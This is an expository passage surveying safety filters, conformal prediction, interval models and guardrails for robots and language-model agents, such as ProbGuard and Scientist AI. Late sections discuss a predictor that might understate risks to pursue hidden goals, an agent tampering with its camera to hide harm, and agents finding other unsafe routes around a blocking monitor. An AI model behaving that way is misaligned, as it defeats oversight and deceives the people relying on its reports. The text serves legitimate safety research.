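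Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the threshold while the robot works and leave the world model and V unchanged. After each step, their program uses the new camera image to recompute the safety value of the last action. If the earlier estimate was too high, the program records the shortfall. Before allowing another planned action, it requires an extra safety margin large enough to cover most of the shortfalls so far.

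A parameter updated at each step determines what counts as "most". In their car test, the target error rate was 20%. Each time a shortfall exceeded the margin, the parameter fell by 0.04, which tended to widen the margin. Otherwise, it rose by 0.01. Four steps without an error therefore cancel one error, so over a long run, errors occur on about one step in five. This holds for any sequence of events, even if conditions change.

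Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft safety guarantee. An error rate of 20% allows about 200 errors in 1,000 steps, and one at the wrong moment may cause a crash. An "error" here means that the safety value, which the program calculates with the same learned V, was lower than predicted. The filter relies on these errors to become more cautious.

In one of their tests, a simulated car used camera images to reach a series of goals among obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. The last row uses a target error rate of 10%.

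| Filter | Steps with a negative safety value | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive threshold | 20 | 0.8 |

The adaptive filter did much better than the fixed one by this measure, though the car reached slightly fewer goals with it. With either filter, the car lost most of its ability to do the task. The middle column also counts steps that the learned V rated as unsafe, which may differ from the number of collisions.

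### The slippery car

Cao and Bansal tested whether the two methods respond when the world model is wrong. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car. They then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as before, so it travelled farther on each step than the model predicted.

With the method of Seo and colleagues, the ensemble's disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal also mapped the disagreement across the car's possible positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone. Every member had learned from runs at the old speed, so they all made the same wrong prediction. Aldomà and colleagues describe the same kind of confident, shared error in image classifiers.

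The car also crashed under the method of Huriot and colleagues, but for another reason. For several steps after the car entered the zone, the recomputed safety values were no lower than the predicted ones, so the program recorded no shortfall and did not raise its threshold. Both values came from a V that the program had learned in a simulator with the wrong speed, so comparing them tested only whether V was consistent with itself. V passed that test even though it didn't match the world.

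Ensemble disagreement can also be misleading over long predictions. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied ensembles in the recurrent state-space model, the type of world model that Cao and Bansal used. It found that disagreement reflects ignorance about a single step, but that over many steps the predictions drift towards parts of the latent space that the training data cover well. The ensemble agrees there, so the reported uncertainty falls while the predicted path moves further from what would happen. For a planner that looks many steps ahead, the reported uncertainty may therefore be lowest for some of the worst predictions.

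Berger and colleagues note that ensembles have worked well in models that use a robot's own joint positions and speeds, so the problem may lie in models that compress images. The car that jumped to safety in Seo and colleagues' example fits this pattern. Seo and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem, so they measure disagreement about each step, including the action, instead of checking whether the predicted state looks familiar. In their test with the car, a method that checked only the predicted state recognised just 56% of unsafe states.

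Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with the next camera image:

1. After each step, the encoder infers the latent state from the new image. The distance between this state and the predicted one is the model's error.
2. The filter picks a radius that covers most of the errors so far, using the same adjustment rule as Huriot and colleagues. An upper limit, set from earlier calibration runs, keeps the radius from growing too large.
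3. The filter searches the latent states within that radius of the next predicted state for the one with the lowest safety value.
4. If that lowest value is below the threshold, the backup policy takes over.

The filter thus replaces a single predicted outcome with an outcome set that grows with the model's recent error, and checks the worst case in that set. When the car entered the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the set grew. The lowest safety value in the set then fell below the threshold, and the backup policy steered the car away from the obstacle.

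The comparison with the camera image is more informative than comparing V with itself, but it still depends partly on the model because the encoder receives the predicted state as well as the image. An encoder that relied heavily on the prediction would understate the error.

### Robot arms, simulated and real

Cao and Bansal next compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which had failed. In one example, an ordinary learned filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save, while the new filter intervened earlier. Under ordinary conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'.

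The comparison was less clear when they changed the length of the model's time step or delayed the camera images to create a mismatch between the model and its surroundings. The new filter had the highest success rate and failed much less often than the ordinary filter and Huriot and colleagues' filter. Seo and colleagues' filter failed least, but it often classed the situation as unfamiliar and handed control to the backup policy, which left many tasks unfinished and eventually made the arm stall. The new filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, partly because the policy that performed the task had not been trained to resume after an interruption.

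Cao and Bansal point out that a failure is irreversible, while an unfinished task does no damage. That is a good reason to accept some unfinished tasks, but it also supports the rival filter. If the only requirement is "never knock over the vase", a stalled arm meets it. Cao and Bansal's filter is better if the arm also has to put the globe on the shelf.

In the hardware test, a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Its world model was trained on 350 successful runs and 150 failed ones. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recordings that had originally succeeded and 20 that had failed under each combination of four filters and three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

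Under ordinary conditions, every filter rescued many of the runs that would have failed. In the second condition, the recorded motion suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan. The new filter and the one from Seo and colleagues still rescued many runs, but the other two rescued few. In the third, the camera images arrived ten steps late, or about two thirds of a second, and the new filter rescued twice as many runs as the next best filter. Cao and Bansal suggest that the late images still looked familiar, so the ensemble's predictions differed little from one another.

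These results are good evidence that comparing predictions with observations helps, but weak evidence about how often the filter fails, because each combination included only 20 runs that needed rescuing. Even if a filter rescued all 20, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 14%. The replays also followed recorded actions, so they couldn't reproduce the stalling seen in the simulation.

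Cao and Bansal prove a theorem about the size of the outcome set. With their hardware settings, it guarantees with 75% probability that the fraction of steps on which the model's error exceeds the set's radius is at most 0.45 plus 17 divided by the number of steps. For a run of 150 steps, or ten seconds, that limit is 56%. The filter may do far better in practice, but a set that can miss the true state on more than half of steps can't support a worst-case guarantee.

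The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal warn that this assumption may fail once the filter intervenes if the calibration runs contain no recoveries. They state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee and that it is reactive, meaning it responds only after errors appear. The filter has time to respond in a slippery zone, where the first errors appear before the crash, but a glass that shatters without warning produces no early errors for it to learn from.

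### Predicting what a language-model agent will do

The robot filters predict the results of actions. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, present a monitor that instead predicts how an agent and its surroundings will behave together, and they apply it to agents that a language model controls. One of their examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor works as follows:

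1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether its absence has reached the time limit. Each possible combination of answers is an *abstract state*.
2. The program records the agent performing its tasks and counts how often each abstract state follows each other one. In the example, 31 of 184 recorded steps from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of about 17%.
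3. Following Laplace's rule, the program adds one to the count of every transition that the expert has not ruled out.
4. While the agent works, the monitor calculates the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state from its current one. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The resulting model is a *Markov chain*, a table of probabilities for moving from each state to the next. It can predict what the agent will probably do next, but it can't compare the risks of two actions the agent might take, because the table has no separate entries for different actions.

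Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Monitor | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halts the agent below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halts the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halts the agent below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halts the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
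| Warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest version cut unsafe outcomes by 94%, mainly by stopping the agent. If no run counts as both unsafe and completed, as seems likely from the first row, then about 87% of runs under this version ended with neither result. Among runs that ended with one or the other, the unsafe share fell only from 41% to 20%. Warnings reduced that share almost as much, to 23%, and the agent still completed most of the tasks it could complete without a monitor.

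They also tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and does not use a language model. The monitor warned before the violation in all seven test scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead. But in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation, and in one of those it came only 0.01 seconds before. A single check takes about 0.1 seconds, so the 0.01-second warning was useless. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

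### What the monitor's statistical bound covers

If ProbGuard has recorded enough runs, its estimate of the probability of staying safe is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ. The number of runs needed depends partly on how much a small error in one transition probability can change the long-run probability. In the driving model, the car stays in the same abstract state on more than 99.9% of steps, so the long-run probability depends on rare exits from that state. Small errors in the probabilities of those exits can grow by a factor of 10 million or more, which makes the required number of runs impractically large.

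For driving, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues therefore skipped the third step and used the raw frequencies. That reduced the requirement to between 185 and 1,016 runs, but it gives every unseen transition a probability of zero. Kueffner and colleagues' coin example shows that this kind of error can change a long-run probability from 1 to 0. The household models, which keep the third step, need between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

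Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs. They acknowledge that this is too few for the bound to apply, but they wanted to see whether the monitor was useful with a realistic amount of data. Even with enough runs, their calculation allows an error (ε) of 0.1, so a stated risk of 5% could mean a true risk of 15%.

The bound also doesn't cover a poor choice of abstract states. The kitchen model records whether the agent has been away for at least ten minutes, but not how long it has been away. An agent that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are in the same abstract state, so the monitor assigns both the same risk. Recording more runs wouldn't fix this. Someone would have to notice the problem and add another fact to the state.

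The probabilities can also become wrong if the agent or environment changes. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues collect all the runs before deployment and do not update the model afterwards. A new language model, a different prompt or an unfamiliar kitchen may change how often each transition occurs. The monitor's warnings can also change this, because they are meant to make the agent behave differently than it did in the recorded runs.

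### How much evidence of this kind exists?

Little evidence so far supports guarantees that cover a whole task. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety in language-model agents. They found that monitoring agents as they work was the most mature way to enforce safety, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons. They rated the certainty of the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as "very low", because each of the seven rested on one or two studies in narrow settings.

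One study in their review found an even harsher trade-off than ProbGuard's. Its system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents then found other unsafe routes. In most settings, they finished fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. Dantas and colleagues also report a benchmark on which language models translated task descriptions into a standard planning language. Only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning, which is a reason to be cautious about letting language models write world models without review.

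In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 163 works on learned world models and related systems. They separate evidence about a model's predictions from evidence about the plans chosen with it, the behaviour that follows, and reliability over long use. Success at one level doesn't establish success at the next. They classify the work of Malik and colleagues as a calibration result that leaves open the question of risk from rare, severe outcomes.

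Wang and colleagues found few experiments that measure both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the plans chosen from its predictions. The robot filters don't provide this evidence because they calculate a safety value, not a probability of failure. ProbGuard does calculate probabilities, which its developers describe as well calibrated, but they don't report how often runs assigned a 10% risk, for example, ended in failure.

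## Can one model supply both sets and probabilities?

Cao and Bansal's filter checks the worst state in a set, but it chooses the set's size using the model's measured errors. Other researchers have combined sets and probabilities in more general ways. A *prediction set* is a set of outcomes with a stated probability of containing the true one, called its *coverage*. An *interval model* gives each outcome a range of probabilities instead of one number. A planner can also keep several complete theories of the world and act on the most alarming one that is still plausible. Each approach relaxes one demand on the world model but leaves others in place.

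### Prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* turns the forecasts of any model, good or bad, into prediction sets. The designer picks a permitted miss rate α, such as 5%, and sets aside n recorded cases that the model did not learn from. For the glass, with n = 1,000 and a model that has the probabilities right, the recipe is:

1. Score each recorded grasp by one minus the probability that the model gave to what happened. *Held* scores 0.10, *slipped* scores 0.901 and *broken* scores 0.999.
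2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Here k is 951. If the record contains 900 *held*, 99 *slipped* and one *broken*, the score in that position is 0.901.
3. For a new grasp, put every outcome that scores 0.901 or less into the set. This gives {*held*, *slipped*}.

The proof assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that the recorded cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it comes in the first k places is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This argument does not depend on the model's accuracy, although a poor model will usually produce larger and less useful sets.

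Conformal prediction therefore doesn't require accurate probabilities and guarantees only one number, the coverage. The danger is that it also doesn't require a complete list of outcomes. A 95% set for the glass leaves out *broken*, which with this record enters the set only if α is below about 0.2%.

Coverage, like calibration, is an average over situations, so if one day in twenty is icy, a 95% set could miss the outcome on every icy day. Kiyani and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee coverage in each situation from a finite sample. As with multicalibration, designers can ask for coverage only within groups that someone has listed.

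The guarantee weakens quickly as plans get longer. If each step has 95% coverage and misses are independent, the probability that all 100 sets in a 100-step run contain the true outcome is only 0.6%. Without independence, there may be no guarantee at all, because 20 steps that each miss in a different 5% of runs are enough to put a miss in every run.

To get 95% coverage over the whole run, a designer can permit a miss rate of 0.05% at each step. That requires at least 1,999 recorded grasps. With fewer, k is larger than n, so no score has rank k and the set has to include every outcome on the designer's list. With exactly 1,999, the set includes *broken* only if one of those grasps broke a glass.

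### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails if the glasses, the weather or the robot's own plans change. In 2021, Gibbs and Candès proposed *adaptive conformal inference*, which changes the miss rate as results come in. After step t, the program updates its working rate α_t by the rule

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the working rate, which tends to enlarge the next set, and a hit raises it slightly. The robot filters of Huriot and colleagues and of Cao and Bansal use the same kind of rule.

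The guarantee on the long-run miss rate needs no assumption about where the outcomes come from:

1. The working rate stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Below zero, the set contains everything, so it can't miss and the rate rises. Above one, the set is empty, so it always misses and the rate falls.
2. After T steps, the updates add up to γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. By step 1, this total can't be much larger than 1 in either direction.
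3. Dividing by γT shows that the fraction of misses is within about 1/(γT) of α.

With γ = 0.01, the miss rate is within about ten percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps and within one point after 10,000.

For the glass, the rule meets a 5% target in an unhelpful way. The set {*held*, *slipped*} misses only once in 1,000 grasps, so the working rate rises until the set shrinks to {*held*}, which misses one time in ten. The program then switches between these two sets and misses about 5% of the time. It would add *broken* to the set only after about ten glasses broke in quick succession.

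### Who should use a prediction set?

Prediction sets suit an agent that wants a high floor under its results most of the time. In the version that Kiyani and colleagues study, the agent chooses an action a(x) for each situation x and states a floor ν(x) such that

Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α,

where u is the payoff and Y is the outcome. The aim is to make the average floor as high as possible. Financial analysts call this kind of floor the *value at risk*.

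If the agent knows only the set and its coverage, Kiyani and colleagues prove that it should use the *max-min* rule, which chooses the action whose worst payoff within the set is highest. When α is below one half, no other rule based on the sets has a better worst-case result.

Their more surprising theorem is that even an agent that knows the full distribution can't get a higher average floor than one with well-chosen sets:

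1. Take the best actions and floors that anyone could find from the full distribution.
2. For each situation, form the set of outcomes in which the chosen action pays at least the floor. By the condition above, these sets contain the true outcome with a probability of at least 1 − α, so they are valid prediction sets.
3. The max-min rule does at least as well on these sets, because the original action already reaches the floor.
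4. Conversely, any valid sets give actions and floors that satisfy the condition, so they can't beat the best ones.

The best sets depend on what is at stake and don't always consist of the most probable outcomes. An outcome that the chosen action handles well can stay in the set without lowering the floor. The permitted misses should go to the situations where leaving an outcome out raises the floor most. Kiyani and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates such sets from any model's forecasts and keeps the coverage guarantee for exchangeable data.

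An agent of this kind ignores how bad the outcomes outside its set are. "Grasp until held" ends with the glass in the gripper 99.89% of the time, so {*held*} is a valid 95% set for the whole plan. If success scores 1 and leaving the glass alone scores 0, an agent following the max-min rule will grasp the glass whether a breakage scores −10 or −10 million.

Wang and Dobriban derive the corresponding rule for an agent that cares about its expected loss. Given a set with coverage 1 − α, the highest expected loss that an action could have is

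(worst loss inside the set) + α × (excess of the worst loss outside the set over the worst inside).

If nothing outside the set is worse, the second term is zero. The formula holds because the worst possible distribution puts probability 1 − α on the worst outcome inside the set and α on the worst outcome outside it.

Suppose success has a loss of 0, leaving the glass alone has a loss of 1, and breaking it has a loss of L. With a 95% set of {*held*}, the formula gives the grasping plan a loss of 0.05L, so the robot leaves the glass alone if L is above 20. With the true probabilities, it would leave the glass alone only if L were above about 900. The robot is therefore too cautious when L is between 20 and 900, because 95% coverage allows a 5% risk of breakage and the true risk is 0.11%.

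Wang and Dobriban tested their method on chest X-rays. In one version, doing nothing has a loss of up to 100 if the patient is ill, and ordering extra tests has a loss of 6 if the patient is healthy. Suppose a 90% set contains only "normal". An agent using the max-min rule does nothing, since that has no loss for a healthy patient. Under Wang and Dobriban's formula, doing nothing has a worst expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the agent orders the tests. With these losses, their method almost eliminated the most serious mistakes, while Kiyani and colleagues' method did much worse as α grew. With milder losses, the two methods had similar worst-case risks, and Wang and Dobriban's had a slightly higher average loss.

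The formula's second term partly brings back the need for a complete list, because somebody has to say how bad an outcome outside the set could be. An upper bound on the damage may be easier to write down than a list of everything that could cause it, but it is still a claim about outcomes nobody has seen. Wang and Dobriban's derivation also assumes that the coverage holds in every situation, but their algorithm guarantees it only on average, so they rely on experiments to show that the rule still helps.

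### Ranges instead of single probabilities

An interval model keeps the list of outcomes and relaxes the numbers. Suppose that tests of the gripper support these ranges:

| Outcome | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| *Held* | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| *Slipped* | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| *Broken* | 0 | 0.002 |

Let V(s) be the probability of success that the planner can guarantee from state s. The *worst-case Bellman update* calculates it from the values of the next states:

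V(s) = max over actions a of [ min over distributions p within the ranges of Σ p(s′)V(s′) ].

With one grasp left, the guaranteed chance of holding the glass is 0.88, the lowest probability of *held*. If the robot has two grasps, *held* is worth 1, *broken* is worth 0, and *slipped* is worth 0.88, because it leaves one more grasp. The planner finds the worst distribution as follows:

1. Give every outcome its lowest probability: 0.88, 0.07 and 0. This leaves 0.05 to assign.
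2. Give as much as possible to the outcome with the lowest value. *Broken* takes 0.002, its limit.
3. Give what is left to the next-lowest outcome. *Slipped* takes the remaining 0.048 and ends up with 0.118.
4. Take the average: 0.88 × 1 + 0.118 × 0.88 + 0.002 × 0 = 0.984.

No distribution within the ranges gives a lower average, because any other choice moves probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Repeating the update for more grasps brings the guarantee to 0.88/0.882, or about 0.9977. "Grasp until held" therefore breaks the glass with a probability of at most 0.0023, about twice the true figure of 0.0011. Kueffner and colleagues point out that the planner doesn't have to compute the exact minimum at each step. Any number no higher than the true average keeps the final guarantee valid.

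The ranges also determine the *may* and *must* lists described earlier. An outcome is on the may list if its highest probability is above zero, and on the must list if its lowest probability is above zero. If a power button may be broken, the probability of "on" ranges from 0 to 1, so the guaranteed chance of success is zero however often the robot presses it. A single probability of 0.5 would instead make success certain if the robot kept pressing.

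Interval models still need a complete list of outcomes, because omitting an outcome is the same as giving it a range from 0 to 0. They can also overestimate risk, because the update uses the worst probabilities for each action separately. Suppose thin glasses tend to break in the gripper and heavy ones tend to break when the robot puts them down. The update uses the worst probabilities for both actions, as if the same glass were both thin and heavy.

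### Learning the ranges from recorded runs

*Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) shows how to learn such a model for planning. The program learns only from recorded runs in which some earlier policy tried to reach various goals. It chooses preconditions as cautiously as Stern and Juba's earlier method, which handled actions with a single result.

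The earlier method also had a rule for ruling out effects: if a fact was false after an action, the action doesn't make it true. That rule fails when results depend on chance, because the effect may simply not have happened that time. Juba and Stern conclude that strict safety is out of reach in this setting, and they use ranges instead. If a fact was false before an action on n recorded occasions, the range for the probability that the action makes it true is:

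- from 0 to ln(1/δ)/n, if it never became true;
- from 1 − ln(1/δ)/n to 1, if it always did;
- the observed frequency plus or minus √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), if it sometimes did.

With a δ of 5%, the first range has an upper limit of 3/n, or 0.001 after 3,000 clean grasps, so *broken* always stays on the list. If one of those 3,000 grasps causes a breakage, the last formula applies and raises the upper limit to 0.025. An exact calculation would give about 0.0016, so the formula is very loose for rare failures.

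Juba and Stern prove that all the ranges are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as each range is computed with δ divided by twice the number of facts times the number of actions. With 20 facts and 10 actions, this raises the limit after 3,000 clean grasps from 0.001 to 0.003. Any success rate the planner can guarantee within the ranges then also holds in the world, with confidence 1 − δ.

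They also prove that the planner will find good policies if it has enough data. If the recorded policies succeed with probability p, the best guaranteed success rate in the learned model averages at least p − ε over new problems of the same kind. With |A| actions, |F| facts and recorded runs that average L steps, their proof requires

4096 · |A|² · |F|³ · L² / ((1 − ε)⁴ε⁴) · ln(4|F||A|/δ)

runs. For 10 actions, 20 facts, 10 steps, an ε of 10% and a δ of 5%, that is about 5 × 10¹⁶ runs. The formula does show that the requirement grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem, but nobody could collect that much data. With fewer runs the safety guarantee still holds, but the ranges are wider and the planner can promise less.

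The method assumes that an action changes each fact independently. Without some such assumption, a model with 20 facts would need about a trillion probabilities per action. But the assumption doesn't fit the glass. If the gripper ends up holding the glass 90% of the time and the glass breaks independently, nine in ten broken glasses would still be in the gripper. Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, instead assume a limit on how many different sets of changes an action can produce. Each set may change any number of facts. This assumption fits many standard planning benchmarks as well as the glass, since grasping it has only three possible results.

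For planners that can't use ranges, Juba and Stern offer a version that takes the midpoint of each range and forbids actions wherever the ranges are too wide. They prove that, for plans up to a chosen length, the stated probability of success is at most 1 + ε times the true one. Even when ε is small, the stated risk of failure can be far too low. With an ε of 1%, a plan with a stated success rate of 99.9% might succeed only 98.9% of the time, and so fail about eleven times as often as stated.

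### The worst plausible theory

Ranges treat each probability separately, but a designer may instead have several complete theories of how the world works. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper limit on the probability of harm when one of these theories is true but nobody knows which. Each theory has a *prior*, its weight before any data arrive, and a *posterior*, its weight afterwards.

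They compare the theories to a committee in which one unidentified member is right. If every member is equally credible, the highest estimate of harm on the committee is a safe upper limit. When some members are less credible, the calculation has to discount their estimates without ignoring the member who is right. The basic bound is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every moment,

true probability of harm ≤ [ max over theories of (posterior × probability of harm) ] / (δ × prior of the true theory).

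The proof has four steps:

1. Let W be 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. Because the data come from the true theory, W never rises on average from one observation to the next.
2. The chance that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price that never rises on average. If such a price multiplied by 1/δ more often than this, buyers could make a profit on average.
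3. So, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.
4. The true theory is one of those in the maximum, so the maximum is at least its posterior times its probability of harm. Dividing by the lower limit from step 3 gives the bound.

This proof doesn't require exchangeable data, so the agent's own choices may influence what it observes. But the divisor can make the bound very loose. With a δ of 0.01 and a prior of 2⁻²⁰, the bound multiplies the maximum by about 100 million. Showing that the risk of harm is below 0.001 would then require a maximum below about 10⁻¹¹. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be far above 1, which would make it useless.

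Their tighter version has no divisor. The program ranks the theories from highest posterior to lowest and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and those ranked above it. The upper limit is the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories gives. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, step 3 implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always kept.

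In the earlier example, the glasses in a batch either never break or break once in 500 grasps, and each theory has a prior of 0.5. With a δ of 5%, α must be just below 0.025. After 1,000 grasps without a breakage, the breakable theory has a posterior of about 0.12, so the average risk over the two theories is 0.00024. The tighter bound is still 0.002, because the breakable theory remains plausible, and the basic bound is 0.0095. After about 1,830 clean grasps, the program drops the breakable theory and the tighter bound falls to zero. If the glasses are breakable, the chance of such a long clean record is 2.6%, which is within the permitted 5%.

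A bound of zero is correct only if there is no other possibility. If the glasses break once in 10,000 grasps, neither theory is true and the proof doesn't apply. All these results assume that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. The designer no longer needs one accurate model, but again needs a complete list, this time of theories. To choose α, the designer also needs a lower limit on the true theory's prior, much as a designer who learns an outcome set needs p_min.

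A long list of theories makes the tighter bound cautious. For a prior of 2⁻²⁰ and a δ of 0.01, α has to be below about one in 100 million. The program might then have to keep tens of millions of theories, and any one of them would block an action if it predicted that the action was certain to cause harm.

Experiments by Bengio and colleagues show the same difficulty on a small scale. An agent could take up to 25 actions, each chosen from ten options. Rewards depended on which of 1,024 equally likely hidden settings was in place, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. A *guardrail* checked each action before it ran and blocked it if its estimated risk was too high.

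With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With an α close to 1, it rarely intervened, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing one. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that used the average risk over all the theories. For a δ of 1%, the theorem's guarantee holds here only if α is below about 0.00001, which makes the guardrail very cautious.

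Even a guardrail that was given the true setting allowed many explosions when it permitted a 10% risk per action. An agent that took that risk 25 times would have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

More data can't always separate two theories. Suppose one theory is about whether a glass breaks and another is about whether the robot's camera records a breakage. As long as the camera works, both make the same predictions, so their relative weights don't change. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with a small enough α, both theories stay in the set until the camera first fails. If the theory about real breakages also counts tampering with the camera as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper.

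### An honest predictor as a guardrail

All these guardrails assume that the program computes its probabilities faithfully. A very capable system with goals of its own might understate a risk to achieve them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the non-profit LawZero, addresses this possibility with a design called Scientist AI. Its central part is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, given a prior and a fixed set of data.

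The guardrail works as follows:

1. A user asks how probable a statement is, and the predictor calculates an answer.
2. The system asks the predictor how likely a designated harm is if it releases this answer, and how likely the harm is if it doesn't.
3. It converts both probabilities p to *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and subtracts one from the other.
4. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by more than a set threshold, the system returns "no prediction".

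LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

This guardrail averages the risk over theories instead of using the risk under the worst plausible theory. For the batch of glasses after 1,000 clean grasps, it would use 0.00024 instead of 0.002. It therefore still needs accurate probabilities, and the paper focuses on training a predictor to report them honestly.

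Two features of the training are meant to prevent hidden goals. The data separate facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records of what people said, so that the predictor learns to explain people's statements instead of imitating them. The training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after it answers.

The main theorem concerns *dangerous* predictors, those that would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a permitted amount over a whole deployment, even with the guardrail in place. The theorem groups predictors into bands by their training error. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can raise that fraction. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. This bound follows directly from the definitions, so it is useful only if there is good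 reason to believe that C and R are small.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues defend a small R by arguing that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

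However, errors often share a cause. A predictor that underrates slow psychological harm could wrongly approve all 10,000 replies because of that one mistake. The ensembles in Cao and Bansal's slippery-car test failed in a similar way. The paper replies that a broad error of this kind would raise the predictor's training error and so put it in a different band. But R is the largest fraction in *any* band, so moving dangerous predictors to another band doesn't remove them from the bound. Nobody can calculate C or R directly, and the paper accepts that tests could show that R is large but couldn't establish that it is small.

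The wider argument rests on further assumptions:

- At least one correct theory is among those the predictor can consider. The paper supports this by allowing any theory that people could express in language, mathematics or computer code. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, however, a correct theory of 1,000 bits has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, far too small for the 2024 bounds to be useful.
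- The guardrail would be safe if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. This is a separate assumption because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could add up to an unacceptable one.
- Withholding an answer is the safe choice. That may be false if, for example, a doctor needs the answer in an emergency.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, not by the true probabilities. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues exclude harm caused by honest mistakes due to a lack of data, and leave open whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. If the data contain no sign that a type of glass can shatter, an honest predictor may give *broken* a probability close to zero, and the guardrail would then let the robot grasp the glass.
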